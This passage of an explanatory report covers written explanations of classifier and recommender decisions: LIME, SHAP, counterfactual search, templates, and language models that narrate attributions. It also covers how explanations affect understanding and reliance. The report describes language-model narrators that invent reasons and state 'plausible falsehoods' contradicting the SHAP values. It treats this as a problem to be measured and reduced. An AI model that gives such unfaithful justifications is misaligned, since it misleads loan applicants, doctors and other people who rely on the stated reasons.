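# Written explanations of classifier and recommender decisions: how they are made and whether they help people

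## What is being explained, to whom, and what counts as helping

Many organisations use statistical models to sort people, cases and products, and they increasingly give a short written reason with the result. A bank gives grounds for refusing a loan, a video site notes why a clip appeared, and a diagnostic program lists the findings that support its output. The research field that produces and tests such reasons is called explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a literature review for the American defence research agency DARPA, describes rule-based programs of the 1970s and 1980s whose designers already wanted to put a program's goals and strategies into words. Those designers could quote the program's explicit rules, but a modern model consists of learned numbers, so the wording of an explanation has to come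 from another source.

A textual explanation is any explanation of an output in ordinary sentences, whether a template, a person or a language model supplied the words. Here are three made-up ones:

> *Loan letter.* "We have declined your application for £8,000. The main reasons were two missed payments in the past year and the share of your credit limit already in use."

> *Video note.* "Why this video? You watched three other videos about sourdough this week."

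> *Diagnosis.* "Probable bacterial pneumonia. The X-ray shows a dense patch in the lower right lung, and the patient has a fever."

The loan letter and the diagnosis accompany the output of a classifier, a model that assigns a case to a category such as "likely to default" or "pneumonia". The video note accompanies the output of a recommender, a system that selects or ranks items for a user. All of these texts are local explanations, meaning that each accounts for one output. A global explanation describes how the model behaves in general, for instance that missed payments weigh more than income across all applicants. Fok and Weld (2023, *In Search of Verifiability*) observe that research on explained decisions deals largely with local explanations. Some of these score each input's influence on the output (feature attribution), and others state what would have had to be different for the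 output to change (counterfactual explanation).

The made-up texts describe different things. The video note describes the viewer's history, which is an input to the recommender. The diagnosis describes a lung, and a human colleague could have written it without using a model. Tintarev and Masthoff (2012), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems*, point out that "to explain" can mean to justify a choice or simply to make something clear by describing it. They note that "It is a funny comedy" may help a viewer choose even if the recommender picked the film by collaborative filtering, which compares the tastes of many users. A rationale is a text that argues for an output but may not come from the computation that produced it.

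### Three readers

The doctor who reads the diagnosis makes the decision with the system's advice. Doctors can examine the patient and overrule the program, so a useful explanation helps them judge whether this particular diagnosis is right. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves the decision only to the extent that it lets the decision maker verify the recommendation.

The viewer is choosing among items a recommender has suggested. The choice of a single video matters little, and the viewer can scroll on. An accurate impression of the item helps, including any reasons to skip it, which is why Tintarev and Masthoff's template for a helpful text puts "not" in brackets: you might (not) like this item because of such and such. It also helps if the viewer can correct the system when it gives too much weight to a brief interest, such as a week of looking up sourdough.

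The loan applicant is a decision subject, a person about whom a system decides. The applicant needs to know whether the bank's data are right, whether the grounds are lawful, and what to change before trying again, rather than whether to follow advice. Mueller and colleagues report the computer scientist Ed Felten's point that people may understand how an algorithm works and still want to know how its decision fits a legal or moral code. This point applies most to the applicant, and a complete technical account would not answer that question.

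One output often has more than one reader. Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, discuss a payment that a model flags as fraud. They argue that a bare "yes" is inadequate because people need to know which factors drove the flag and how confident the prediction is. An investigator at the bank would use that information to decide whether to block the card. But an explanation such as "unusual merchant category, confidence 91%" does little to help the customer, whose problem is that the card has stopped working.

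### Aims, and how they collide

Tintarev and Masthoff list seven aims for explanations in recommenders, and later reviews have used the list as a starting point:

- transparency, explaining how the system works;
- scrutability, letting users tell the system it is wrong;
- trust, raising users' confidence in the system;
- effectiveness, helping users make good decisions;
- persuasiveness, convincing users to try or buy;
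- efficiency, helping users decide faster;
- satisfaction, making the system easier or more pleasant to use.

In everyday terms, transparency is about understanding and scrutability is about control. The list has no separate entry for contesting or changing an outcome, which is unsurprising in a field where users can ignore the output. But for someone subject to a decision, being able to contest or change it may matter most.

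Persuasiveness and effectiveness conflict most clearly. *Knowledge-aware Autoencoders for Explainable Recommender Sytems* (2018) measures both with film ratings. Persuasiveness is the rating a user gives after reading the explanation minus the rating before it, averaged over users and films. Effectiveness is based on the absolute difference between the rating after reading and the rating after watching the trailer, so a smaller number is better. Suppose a viewer expects to give a thriller 3 stars out of 5. A glowing explanation raises that to 5, but after watching the trailer the viewer rates the film 2. The explanation has a persuasion score of +2 and an error of 3. A plainer explanation that mentions the slow plot might have lowered the expectation to 2, for a persuasion score of −1 and an error of zero. A company that counts clicks will prefer the glowing explanation, even though the plainer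 one would have served the viewer better.

Different parties therefore care about different scores. *Measuring "Why" in Recommender Systems* (2022), a survey of evaluation methods, associates effectiveness with users, persuasiveness with providers, and transparency and scrutability with the people who design the models. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) notes that a more transparent explanation need not raise trust if it reveals undesirable behaviour. In that case, a fall in trust is arguably a sign that the explanation worked. Mueller and colleagues accept persuasion as a goal of explanation, but only as a consequence of understanding how the system works and what mistakes it can make. In the recommender literature, persuasion is often a goal in its own right, and a high score for it does not show whether anyone understood anything. This is why Tintarev and Masthoff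 demand that every evaluation state which aim it is investigating.

### Faithful and plausible

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reports what determined the output, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a reader. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that researchers have often treated the two as the same, and that an explanation can have either without the other.

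The pneumonia classifier could have learned a shortcut. Say the hospital uses a portable scanner for its sickest patients, the scanner prints a distinctive label in the corner of each image, and the model responds to that label. The text about a dense patch in the lower right lung is then plausible but unfaithful. The patient may really have the patch, but it had no part in the output. "The image carries the label of the portable scanner" is faithful, though no doctor would accept it as a reason for diagnosing pneumonia. It would still be more valuable to read than the text about the patch, because it exposes the model's fault.

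Plausibility also depends on the reader's knowledge and biases, according to *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022), which holds that user studies can assess it. Faithfulness is harder to assess. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge it by inspection, since anyone who knew how the model reached its output would not need the explanation. In their view, readers' ratings of an explanation's quality measure plausibility. Because an explanation is an approximation and loses information by definition, they also argue for judging its degree of faithfulness for particular models and inputs, rather than giving a yes-or-no verdict.

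Usefulness is separate from both. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, calls it utility and defines it as helping users achieve their intended goals. Jacovi and Goldberg use a thought experiment to show that an explanation can be useful without being faithful. In it, a system highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon find the punctuation unconvincing, reject the output in those cases and make better decisions, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model worked.

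Fok and Weld use the same separation to argue that, for a single isolated decision, being able to check the answer matters more than having a faithful explanation, and that a justification written after the fact will do if it makes checking possible. This is persuasive for the doctor but much less so for the loan applicant, because an unfaithful explanation may lead the applicant to spend a year repairing a credit record that had no influence on the refusal. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who reads a prediction of reoffending and assumes that the accompanying explanation describes how the model reached it. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind in that situation.

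### Measuring understanding and reliance

Simulatability is how well a reader can predict the model's output on a new or altered case. In what Jacovi and Goldberg call forward simulation, people see an input and its explanation, have no access to the model, and must say what the model decided. A test with an altered case might show someone the loan letter and then ask whether the model would approve the same applicant without the missed payments. The experimenter runs the model on the altered application to check the answer. A comparison group answers without reading the explanation, because people will get some of these questions right by common sense alone.

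*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes reliance on advice, which is a behaviour, from trust, which is an attitude. A customer may distrust a bank adviser and still decide that following the advice is the best option. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) adds other influences on reliance, such as wanting to save time or reduce workload.

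Appropriate reliance means following a system's advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Following wrong advice is over-reliance, and overriding correct advice is under-reliance. The counts below are invented for two groups of doctors. Each group makes 100 yes-or-no decisions, and the advice is right in 70 of them.

| | No explanation: followed | No explanation: overridden | With explanation: followed | With explanation: overridden |
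|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice right (70 cases) | 63 | 7 | 70 | 0 |
| Advice wrong (30 cases) | 18 | 12 | 25 | 5 |

Without the explanation, the doctors followed right advice in 63 of 70 cases (90%) and overrode wrong advice in 12 of 30 (40%). With it, they followed right advice in all 70 cases and overrode wrong advice in 5 of 30 (17%). Both groups made 75 correct decisions, so a study that reported only accuracy would show no effect. But the explanation made the doctors more likely to follow advice, whether it was right or wrong, and over-reliance (following wrong advice) rose from 18 cases to 25.

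A count of how often people follow advice is no better on its own. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of ten yes-or-no decisions in which seven recommendations are right and the person follows seven. If the person follows the seven right recommendations and rejects the three wrong ones, every decision is correct. If the person follows all three wrong recommendations and four right ones, accuracy is 40%. A person who cannot tell good advice from bad and follows 70% of recommendations in the long run can expect to be correct 58% of the time, which is worse than the 70% from accepting everything. Recent experiments, including one on used-car prices in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), therefore separate the two parts of appropriate reliance, which are following right advice and rejecting wrong advice.

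The four cells do not record what a person thought before seeing the advice. A doctor who had already settled on pneumonia and then receives the advice "pneumonia" has not clearly relied on it. Schemmer and colleagues therefore ask people to decide before and after seeing the advice, and they discard cases where the first decision and the advice agree. Schoeffer and colleagues object that many real decisions include no independent first judgement, and that people may cling to an initial guess. Designs with and without a first decision measure somewhat different things, so results from one do not automatically apply to the other.

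Fok and Weld have a deeper objection to grading reliance by outcomes. Suppose two identical loan applications get the same advice, "unlikely to default", but one borrower repays and the other defaults. By the definition above, a loan officer who followed the advice both times relied appropriately once and inappropriately once, although nothing distinguished the two cases. Fok and Weld would instead call reliance appropriate when the person defers to the system wherever it can be expected to do better. Their objection is sound for any single decision where chance plays a large part. It has less force when outcomes are used to calculate rates over many cases, as they normally are in experiments.

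### Feeling that one understands

Many studies measure understanding by asking people whether they understood. *Knowledge-aware Autoencoders* scores transparency as the percentage of users who respond positively to a statement beginning "I understood the reason why". *Effects of interactivity and presentation on review-based explanations for recommendations* (2021) has users rate from 1 to 5 how much they agree with statements about transparency, effectiveness and trust.

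Such an answer records the reader's impression and doesn't depend on any fact about the model. For example, a doctor might read that the classifier with the scanner-label shortcut relied on the dense patch in the lung. The explanation is false, but the doctor finds it clear and easy to believe, and so rates their understanding 5 out of 5. Asked what the model would output if the label were cropped out of the image, the same doctor answers "still pneumonia" and is wrong. Tintarev and Masthoff similarly distinguish perceived from objective effectiveness, and prefer the objective measure partly because the perceived one may overlap with satisfaction.

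Self-reports are still the right way to measure some things, such as whether people enjoy a recommender more with explanations, because that is a question about their own experience. The mistake is to treat those ratings as evidence that people know more or make better decisions. Fok and Weld caution that explanations can make people more confident and make a system seem more useful without improving performance.

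This report first reviews tests that score explanations without human readers, then controlled experiments on whether people understand a model and whether they decide better with its advice. It then turns to studies of recommender users, audits of platforms, surveys and interviews, and finally records of the reasons people received for decisions about them.

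## How a model's output becomes a written reason

To produce a written reason, most systems first identify which inputs mattered to the output, then use a template or a language model to put the result into words. Both steps lose information and can introduce errors, so even an accurate description of a poor analysis can mislead. Some systems skip the analysis and generate the reason directly.

### LIME: a simple model fitted around one case

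LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, is a feature attribution method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). It needs no access to the inside of the model, only the ability to send in inputs and read the outputs. Suppose a spam filter gives the message "Claim your free prize today" a spam probability of 0.92. LIME proceeds in four steps:

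1. Perturb the input. LIME makes many variants of the message by deleting words at random, such as "Claim your prize today" or "your free today".
2. Query the model. The filter scores every variant. Without "free" the probability might drop to 0.70, and without "today" it might stay at 0.91.
3. Weight by closeness. Variants that keep most of the original words count for more in the next step.
4. Fit a simple model. LIME fits a linear model to the weighted scores, which gives each word one number. It also caps how many words may have a number, so that a person can read the result.

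Here the result might be +0.35 for "prize", +0.20 for "free" and zero for the other words. LIME chooses the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L is the squared error between g and the real model f, weighted by closeness π, and Ω is a penalty for complexity.

A sentence built from an attribution can expose a classifier's faults to a developer, even if the sentence looks absurd. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a classifier sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and was right on 94% of test posts. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

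The explanation can already depart from the model at this stage. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear fit if the model is strongly non-linear even close to the case. The units that LIME hides can also be unsuitable. They give the example of a model that labels sepia photographs "retro". Hiding patches of the image cannot explain this label, because the colour is everywhere. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that fitting a LIME explanation involves several sources of uncertainty. One run may therefore rank "prize" above "free" and another may reverse them, but readers cannot tell this from a sentence naming the main word. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest estimating how well the simple model fits and showing users the estimate.

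### SHAP: sharing out the difference from a baseline

Lundberg and Lee proposed SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). SHAP divides the difference between a model's actual output and a baseline output among the inputs. It does this with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together.

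Take a made-up model that estimates the risk of default from two facts about an applicant:

| Facts present | Estimated risk |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.30 |
| High debt only | 0.50 |
| Missed payment only | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.70 |

An applicant with both high debt and a missed payment has a risk of 0.70, which is 0.40 above the baseline of 0.30. The debt's share of this increase depends on which fact is added first. High debt adds 0.20 if it comes first, raising the risk from 0.30 to 0.50, and 0.30 if it comes after the missed payment, raising the risk from 0.40 to 0.70. The Shapley value is the average over all orders, which is 0.25 for the debt. The missed payment adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.20 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.15.

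The general formula for the share φ of input i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

F is the set of all inputs. The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i, and f(S) is the model's output when only the inputs in S are known. The second bracket is the change from adding i, and the first is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With two facts, that proportion is always one half:

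- high debt: ½ (0.50 − 0.30) + ½ (0.70 − 0.40) = 0.25
- missed payment: ½ (0.40 − 0.30) + ½ (0.70 − 0.50) = 0.15

The baseline and the shares add up to the output (0.30 + 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.70), a property that Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. They also require that a missing input get a share of zero, and that an input's share never fall when the model changes so that the input contributes more. They prove that among methods that add up one number per input, only Shapley values meet all three conditions, so LIME with its usual settings fails at least one of them.

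The proof does not establish whether one number per input is enough. High debt alone adds 0.20 and a missed payment alone adds 0.10, but together they add 0.40. The extra 0.10 arises only because the applicant has both problems, and the Shapley rule splits it equally between them.

SHAP also needs a definition of an unknown input, since most models cannot run with missing data. Lundberg and Lee average the model's output over the values the missing input might have. To make this practical, they often assume that inputs are independent, so the calculation may combine one person's salary with another's occupation. Their baseline is the average prediction when nothing about the case is known. The example above instead uses an applicant with neither problem as the baseline. A different baseline would change the shares, even for the same model and applicant.

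Two facts produce four combinations, but twenty produce more than a million, so the exact calculation soon becomes too large. Software therefore samples combinations or uses shortcuts for particular kinds of model. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP fits a weighted linear model, much as LIME does, but with weights that make the result approach the Shapley values.

### Counterfactuals: what would have reversed the decision

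Suppose the lender refuses anyone whose estimated risk is 0.45 or above. It would refuse the applicant with both problems, whose risk is 0.70. Without the high debt, the risk would be 0.40 and the lender would approve the loan. Without the missed payment, the risk would be 0.50 and the lender would still refuse. The attribution lists both problems as contributing facts, but only removing the high debt would have reversed the decision by itself.

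In *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) trace such mismatches to the difference between a prediction and a decision. SHAP normally explains the risk score, regardless of the lender's threshold for refusing a loan. One could instead apply the Shapley formula to the decision, counting refusal as 1 and approval as 0. The table shows both calculations for three different thresholds.

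| Lender refuses at | What would have led to approval | Shares of the risk (debt, missed payment) | Shares of the decision (debt, missed payment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 or above | Removing both facts | 0.25, 0.15 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| 0.45 or above | Removing the debt | 0.25, 0.15 | 1, 0 |
| 0.60 or above | Removing either fact | 0.25, 0.15 | 0.5, 0.5 |

The shares of the risk are the same for all three lenders. The shares of the decision do better at 0.45, but they do not distinguish a lender who would require the applicant to fix both problems from one who would accept either fix. Fernández-Loría and colleagues prove the same point with their own small formulas, including one in which the input with the largest Shapley value has no effect on the decision. In that formula the score is A + B + 10AC + 10BC, each letter is 1 if a fact is present and 0 if not, and the system acts when the score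 reaches 1. With all three facts present, the score is 22 and the Shapley values are 6 for A, 6 for B and 10 for C. Removing C leaves a score of 2, so the system still acts. It stops acting only if both A and B are removed.

SHAP was built to explain predictions, so they do not regard this as a flaw. But an applicant who wants to know what to change needs a counterfactual explanation.

To generate one, a program searches for a changed input that gets a different output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, treat this as an optimisation problem. They look for an altered case x′ that minimises

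λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where y′ is the desired output and d measures the distance from the real case x. The program raises λ until the output is close enough to the target. The distance term keeps the changes small.

The way distance between inputs is measured determines which facts appear in the explanation. Wachter and colleagues trained a network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, their score on the LSAT entrance exam and their race. One student had a grade average of 3.1, an LSAT score of 39 and a slightly above-average prediction. They looked for the smallest change to the student's inputs that would make the prediction exactly average. With plain squared distance, the main change was a drop in grade average from 3.1 to 1.5. When they scaled each input by how much it normally varies, the grade average stayed at 3.1 and the LSAT score fell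 to 34. The program then printed "If your LSAT was 34.0, you would have an average predicted score". Both answers are true of the same network. For the two Black students in the sample, the printed sentences also listed being white as one of the changes, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race.

Fernández-Loría and colleagues use a different search, which replaces input values with defaults such as the average. It starts with the changes that lower the score most, combines them until the decision flips, and then removes any that were unnecessary. They tested it on loans from the lending platform Lending Club, with a simulated lender that refused applicants whose default risk exceeded 23%. For one applicant who wanted $28,000, SHAP ranked the loan amount as the most important input. The search found six separate counterfactual explanations, all equally true, so a letter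 with room for only one would have to omit the other five. For example, the lender would have approved either a smaller loan or the same loan if the applicant had an average income and a longer credit history.

Some methods therefore return several answers. DiCE, from *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (2019), scores a set of altered cases higher when they reach the desired output, stay close to the original and differ from one another. *Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge* (2026) still uses this definition and describes the diversity term as a guard against redundant answers. The search can fail to find a case that reaches the desired output, so a program has to check each case before presenting it as a way to get that output.

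A correct counterfactual describes how the model's output would change if some inputs changed and all others stayed fixed, but in practice the others seldom stay fixed. For example, an applicant who pays off a debt by taking a better-paid job also changes their income and length of employment. Wachter and colleagues accept this simplification because a model of how such facts affect one another would be very hard to build and explain.

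### One refusal, two sentences

For the lender with the 0.45 threshold, the two explanations might read:

> *From the attribution.* "Your high debt added most to your estimated risk, and a missed payment also added to it."

> *From the counterfactual.* "We would have approved your application if your debt had not been high."

Both are accurate, but the prose leaves out much of what the calculation contained:

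- The sizes. "Most" fits shares of 0.25 and 0.15, but it would fit 0.39 and 0.01 equally well.
- The interaction. A quarter of the increase in risk (0.10 of 0.40) arises only because the applicant has both problems.
- The baseline. The risk rose from 0.30, the figure for an applicant with neither problem, and the reader is not told who the comparison is with.
- The threshold. The reader cannot tell whether the refusal was a close call.

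An applicant who reads only the attribution might clear up the missed payment first, because that is quicker than paying off the debt, and be refused again. An applicant who reads only the counterfactual learns what to change but not that the missed payment also counted, which would matter at the stricter lender with the 0.35 threshold.

### Templates

A template is a fixed sentence with blanks, such as "The main factor was ___, followed by ___". A program fills the blanks from the attribution, so the sentence cannot give a reason that isn't in the attribution. *Saliency Map Verbalization* (2022) uses such templates to list the words that mattered most to a text classifier. Listing every word's score would be too long to be useful, so the templates leave most of them out.

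Leaving out evidence can make an explanation one-sided. *MorphoSHAP* (2026), a method for image classifiers, writes its text with rules instead of a language model to keep it tied to the Shapley values. It adds up the contributions of each kind of shape in the image, discards the kinds that counted against the predicted class, and describes up to three of the rest by size and geometry. The paper calls the result strictly faithful, and each phrase does match a number, but a reader who sees only supporting evidence cannot tell how close the decision was.

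The written reason also depends on the unit of text it quotes. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compares templates that quote a document's most influential sentence, its most influential single words, or both. All three use the same attribution method, but each gives the reader a different text.

Templates also work in conversation. *Enhancing ML Model Interpretability* (Bokstaller, Altheimer and colleagues, 2025) describes TalkToModel, a dialogue system in which a language model translates the user's question into a formal query and templates supply the answer. Using templates leaves the system less room to make things up, but also restricts the questions it can answer. Bokstaller and colleagues therefore fine-tuned a language model to discuss SHAP values for a model that predicts battery health. They wanted it to connect the numbers with knowledge about batteries. That knowledge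 may be correct and useful, but it comes from the language model's training and may have played no part in the prediction.

### Models trained on human reasons

Before large language models were widely available, researchers trained smaller models to write reasons using examples written by people. Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) did this in *e-SNLI* for a task in which a classifier reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. For instance, the made-up pair "A man is playing a guitar on stage" and "The man is asleep" would have the label "contradiction".

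*NILE* (2020) describes how crowd workers highlighted the words that could explain the correct label, then used them to write a reason. For the guitar pair, a worker might write "A man cannot play a guitar while asleep". *NILE*'s developers removed reasons that merely repeated one of the sentences in full, which left about 532,000 training examples. Camburu and colleagues trained models on such reasons to output a full-sentence justification with the label.

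In the training data, workers explained why a label was correct without knowing how any classifier would reach it, so a model trained on this data can give reasons that don't match its computation. It might choose "contradiction" because the word "asleep" often appeared with that label in training. It could still write the sentence about playing a guitar while asleep as a rationale, because it had learned to produce sentences of that kind.

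### Language models as narrators

LLM narration keeps the attribution or counterfactual and has a large language model write it up. Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, called their version XAIstories and used GPT-4 as the writer. For tables of data, such as loan applications, the prompt contains:

- a description of the data and of what the classifier predicts;
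- an account of how SHAP works;
- the prediction, and whether it turned out to be correct;
- a table with the value and SHAP value of every input;
- a request for a plausible, fluent story of at most eight sentences that uses the largest SHAP values and ends with a summary.

With this prompt, GPT-4's text can differ from the classifier's computation for several reasons. The prompt explicitly calls for plausibility. It also includes whether the prediction was right, which is information the classifier could not have had. GPT-4 can also misread the table. In the sample credit story, it wrote that the applicant lives in their own house, when the applicant actually rents.

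For images, the system blurs one part at a time until the classifier's answer changes. In one example, the classifier had mistaken a lighthouse for a missile, and blurring a cloud changed its answer. GPT-4's explanation was that the cloud might resemble a missile's trail. This was a guess, because the test had shown only that the cloud affected the answer.

In the first of four surveys by Martens and colleagues, 82 members of the public wrote their own explanations of image classification errors and compared them with GPT-4's. Readers found GPT-4's stories based on counterfactuals at least as convincing as their own in 75.4% of responses. The stories GPT-4 wrote without being given a counterfactual were nearly as persuasive, at 66.8%.

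In the second survey, 66 members of the public found the SHAP stories convincing 93.2% of the time. They did not see the SHAP values, so they could not have noticed a misreported one. The third survey showed 36 data scientists both the stories and the values, and they found the stories convincing 77.8% of the time. Only 38.9% of them felt more confident in their own understanding with the stories, though 91.7% expected a general audience to benefit. Five objected that the stories made assumptions that might not be correct.

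The fourth survey tested understanding. Its 68 participants answered questions about credit decisions, sometimes with a story and sometimes with a SHAP plot:

| Task | Correct with story | Correct with plot |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the best one-sentence summary of the reasons | 83.8% | 33.8% |
| Predict the effect of changing two inputs | 64.7% | 48.5% |
| Choose the statement that matches the explanation | 67.6% | 61.7% |
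| Make the same credit decision as the model | 44.1% | 44.1% |

The differences on the first two tasks are statistically significant. The largest gain was on picking a summary, and it may have arisen because the prompt made every story end with one. The second task is better evidence because readers had to apply what they had read. However, the study compared the stories with a technical plot that many lay readers cannot interpret, and a plain template might have done as well as a story.

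*Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) added a check on the writing. The system has two parts, both running on GPT-4o. One part, the Narrator, receives the most important inputs as triples of name, value and contribution. For the applicant above, these would be (debt, high, 0.25) and (payments, one missed, 0.15). It also receives a note on how to read the triples, a line about what the model predicts, and a few sample texts in the style the user wants.

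The Grader then scores each text on accuracy (whether the values and directions match the triples), completeness (whether any are missing), fluency (how closely the style matches the samples) and conciseness (word count). If a text scores too low, the system can show the usual chart instead. At first the Grader often missed a wrong direction when the number was right, so Zytek and colleagues added an instruction to check the direction.

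Zytek and colleagues found that with more sample texts, the Narrator came closer to the desired style and length but made more errors. When a sample contained a comparative phrase such as "the larger file size", the Narrator wrote similar phrases, although nothing in the triple shows how large files usually are. The Grader marked such texts as inaccurate because it could not check them. The researchers suggest supplying the typical values along with the triples.

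Later systems send the errors back for correction. In He and Martens's (2026) *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, one language model writes the text and another extracts the rank, direction and value it gives for each input. A simple program compares these with the SHAP table, and the first model revises the text. In one example, the draft gave a student's rating for going out with friends as 5 instead of 4, said that weekend drinking counted in the student's favour when it counted against, and swapped the order of two factors. With the best model, two rounds of revision cut the number of unfaithful texts from 30 in 100 to 3. The method relies on the SHAP values describing the classifier correctly, so it cannot catch errors in those values.

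The remaining errors are systematic. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) had five language models explain unfavourable decisions. The most common error was what they call a plausible falsehood, a reason that sounds sensible but contradicts the SHAP values. In their credit model, for instance, having no checking account counted in the applicant's favour, but weaker language models presented it as a reason for refusal. Two small models presented 51% to 59% of favourable facts as reasons against the person, compared with 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

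When every important fact favoured the person but the prediction was still unfavourable, two of the language models made up a reason, such as past "challenges" for students who had never failed a class. The narrator needs the person's details to write a coherent story, but those details can include facts the classifier never used. Several models cited a student's poor health as a cause despite a statement in the prompt that health had played no part. Van den Bulck and colleagues found that leaving such protected details out of the prompt removed most of these mentions, but not the errors that came from the narrator's expectations about the remaining facts.

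### One model that decides and explains

A language model can also classify the input itself. A moderator might give it a post and ask for a label and a reason, and the model might answer, "Hate speech, because the post calls immigrants vermin." There is no separate attribution here, so there is no table of numbers to compare with the stated reason.

If the model writes the label first, the reason comes too late to affect it. The model produces words that fit the post and the label, and it would probably have produced a fluent reason for the opposite label too. If it writes the reason first, the reason becomes part of the input for the label and can influence it, but may not determine it. The model might have given the same label because of a hashtag that the reason leaves out.

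One can still test the model's own rationale from outside with LIME or a counterfactual search, for example by deleting the word "vermin" and checking whether the label changes. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* compares such self-written rationales with sentences made from attributions.

### How recommenders get their reasons

Recommenders can explain an item through its connections to other users, other items or its own properties. The oldest approach uses similar users. Suppose three people with tastes like the viewer's have rated a thriller 5, 4 and 2, with similarity weights of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5. The weighted average is (4.5 + 2.4 + 1.0) / 2.0 = 3.95, and the note reads "People with similar taste liked this film". The note is broadly true, but it leaves out the rating of 2 and how similar each person's taste is to the viewer's.

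A reason based on similar items might read "Because you watched *Heat*". The score may combine dozens of films the viewer has watched, but the explanation names only one. If the system picks the most recognisable title instead of the one with the most weight, the explanation omits the main cause. The word "similar" can also mislead, since two films may count as similar only because the same people watched both.

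Reasons based on item features, such as "You like slow-paced thrillers", are faithful if the recommender scores films by pace and genre. If it uses only viewing patterns, the features are a description added afterwards.

A knowledge graph stores facts as links between people, items and properties. A path through it might run from the viewer to *Heat*, from *Heat* to its director Michael Mann, and from Mann to *Collateral*. A template turns this path into "You liked *Heat*, and this film has the same director". Even if every link is true, the path influenced the ranking only if the recommender used it to score the film. A separate program may instead have found the path after the film was chosen. Large graphs usually contain many such paths, so the program has to choose among them.

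Many recommenders instead learn latent factors, which are hidden numbers that summarise patterns in the ratings and usually have no obvious meaning. *From latent factors to language* (Manderlier, Lecron and colleagues, 2025) uses a latent-factor model designed to be readable. Each factor is a type of user with its own rating from 1 to 5 for every film, and each real user is a mixture of types. If a viewer is 70% a type that would give a film 5 and 30% a type that would give it 3, the predicted rating is 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 3 = 4.4.

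The calculation is easy to follow, but the text shown to users leaves it out. A language model first describes each type in up to 100 words, based on the titles, genres and predicted ratings of all the films. In response to a second prompt, it explains a recommendation in two sentences meant to spark interest. Under this prompt, it must not mention the factorisation or the weights, and must describe similarities of theme, tone and style. The recommender has no data on tone or style, so the language model has to infer them from the titles and genres or from what it learned about the films in training.

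The text also leaves out the role of chance in choosing the films. To add variety, Manderlier and colleagues draw three films at random from up to 20 with predicted ratings of at least 4, favouring those with higher ratings. This raised the number of different films recommended from 56 to 95 out of 100. A viewer may therefore read a persuasive account of why a film suits them when another film with a higher predicted rating was not drawn.

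Manderlier and colleagues also had the language model write reasons from the user's viewing history. They gave it the recommended film and the films the user had rated 4 stars or more, and it looked for connections. They state that these texts do not show how their recommender works, because the recommender never compares a new film directly with films the user has liked.

A language model can also draw on reviews, producing a reason such as "Reviewers praise the tense final hour" even if the recommender has never processed a review. Some systems link the text more closely to the ranking. Manderlier and colleagues describe LLM-SRR, which adds information from reviews to a knowledge graph and then looks for explanatory paths, and XRec, which feeds a recommender's learned numbers into the language model that writes the reason. They also describe LR-Recsys, in which a language model writes explanations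 first and the recommender takes them as inputs. The text can then affect what the system recommends, although the recommender may give it little weight.

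## Tests of the text without human readers

Researchers can use automated tests to check many of the steps between a model's decision and its written explanation, and a text can pass one test and fail another. When a system puts an attribution into words, they can check whether the attribution matches the model and whether the text matches the attribution. When a language model gives its own reasons, they compare those reasons with the factors that change its answer.

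### Does the attribution match the model?

The most direct test is to alter the input and run the model again. The spam filter in the earlier example gave "Claim your free prize today" a probability of 0.92, and LIME credited "prize" with 0.35 and "free" with 0.20. If those numbers are right, deleting "prize" should lower the probability to about 0.57, and deleting both words should lower it to about 0.37. Suppose the filter actually returns 0.58 and 0.55. The attribution was then about right for "prize", but deleting "free" as well lowered the probability by only 0.03, not 0.20. A tester would repeat this over many messages and compare the changes with those from deleting words at random. The results should be treated with some caution, because a message with missing words may be unlike anything in the filter's training data.

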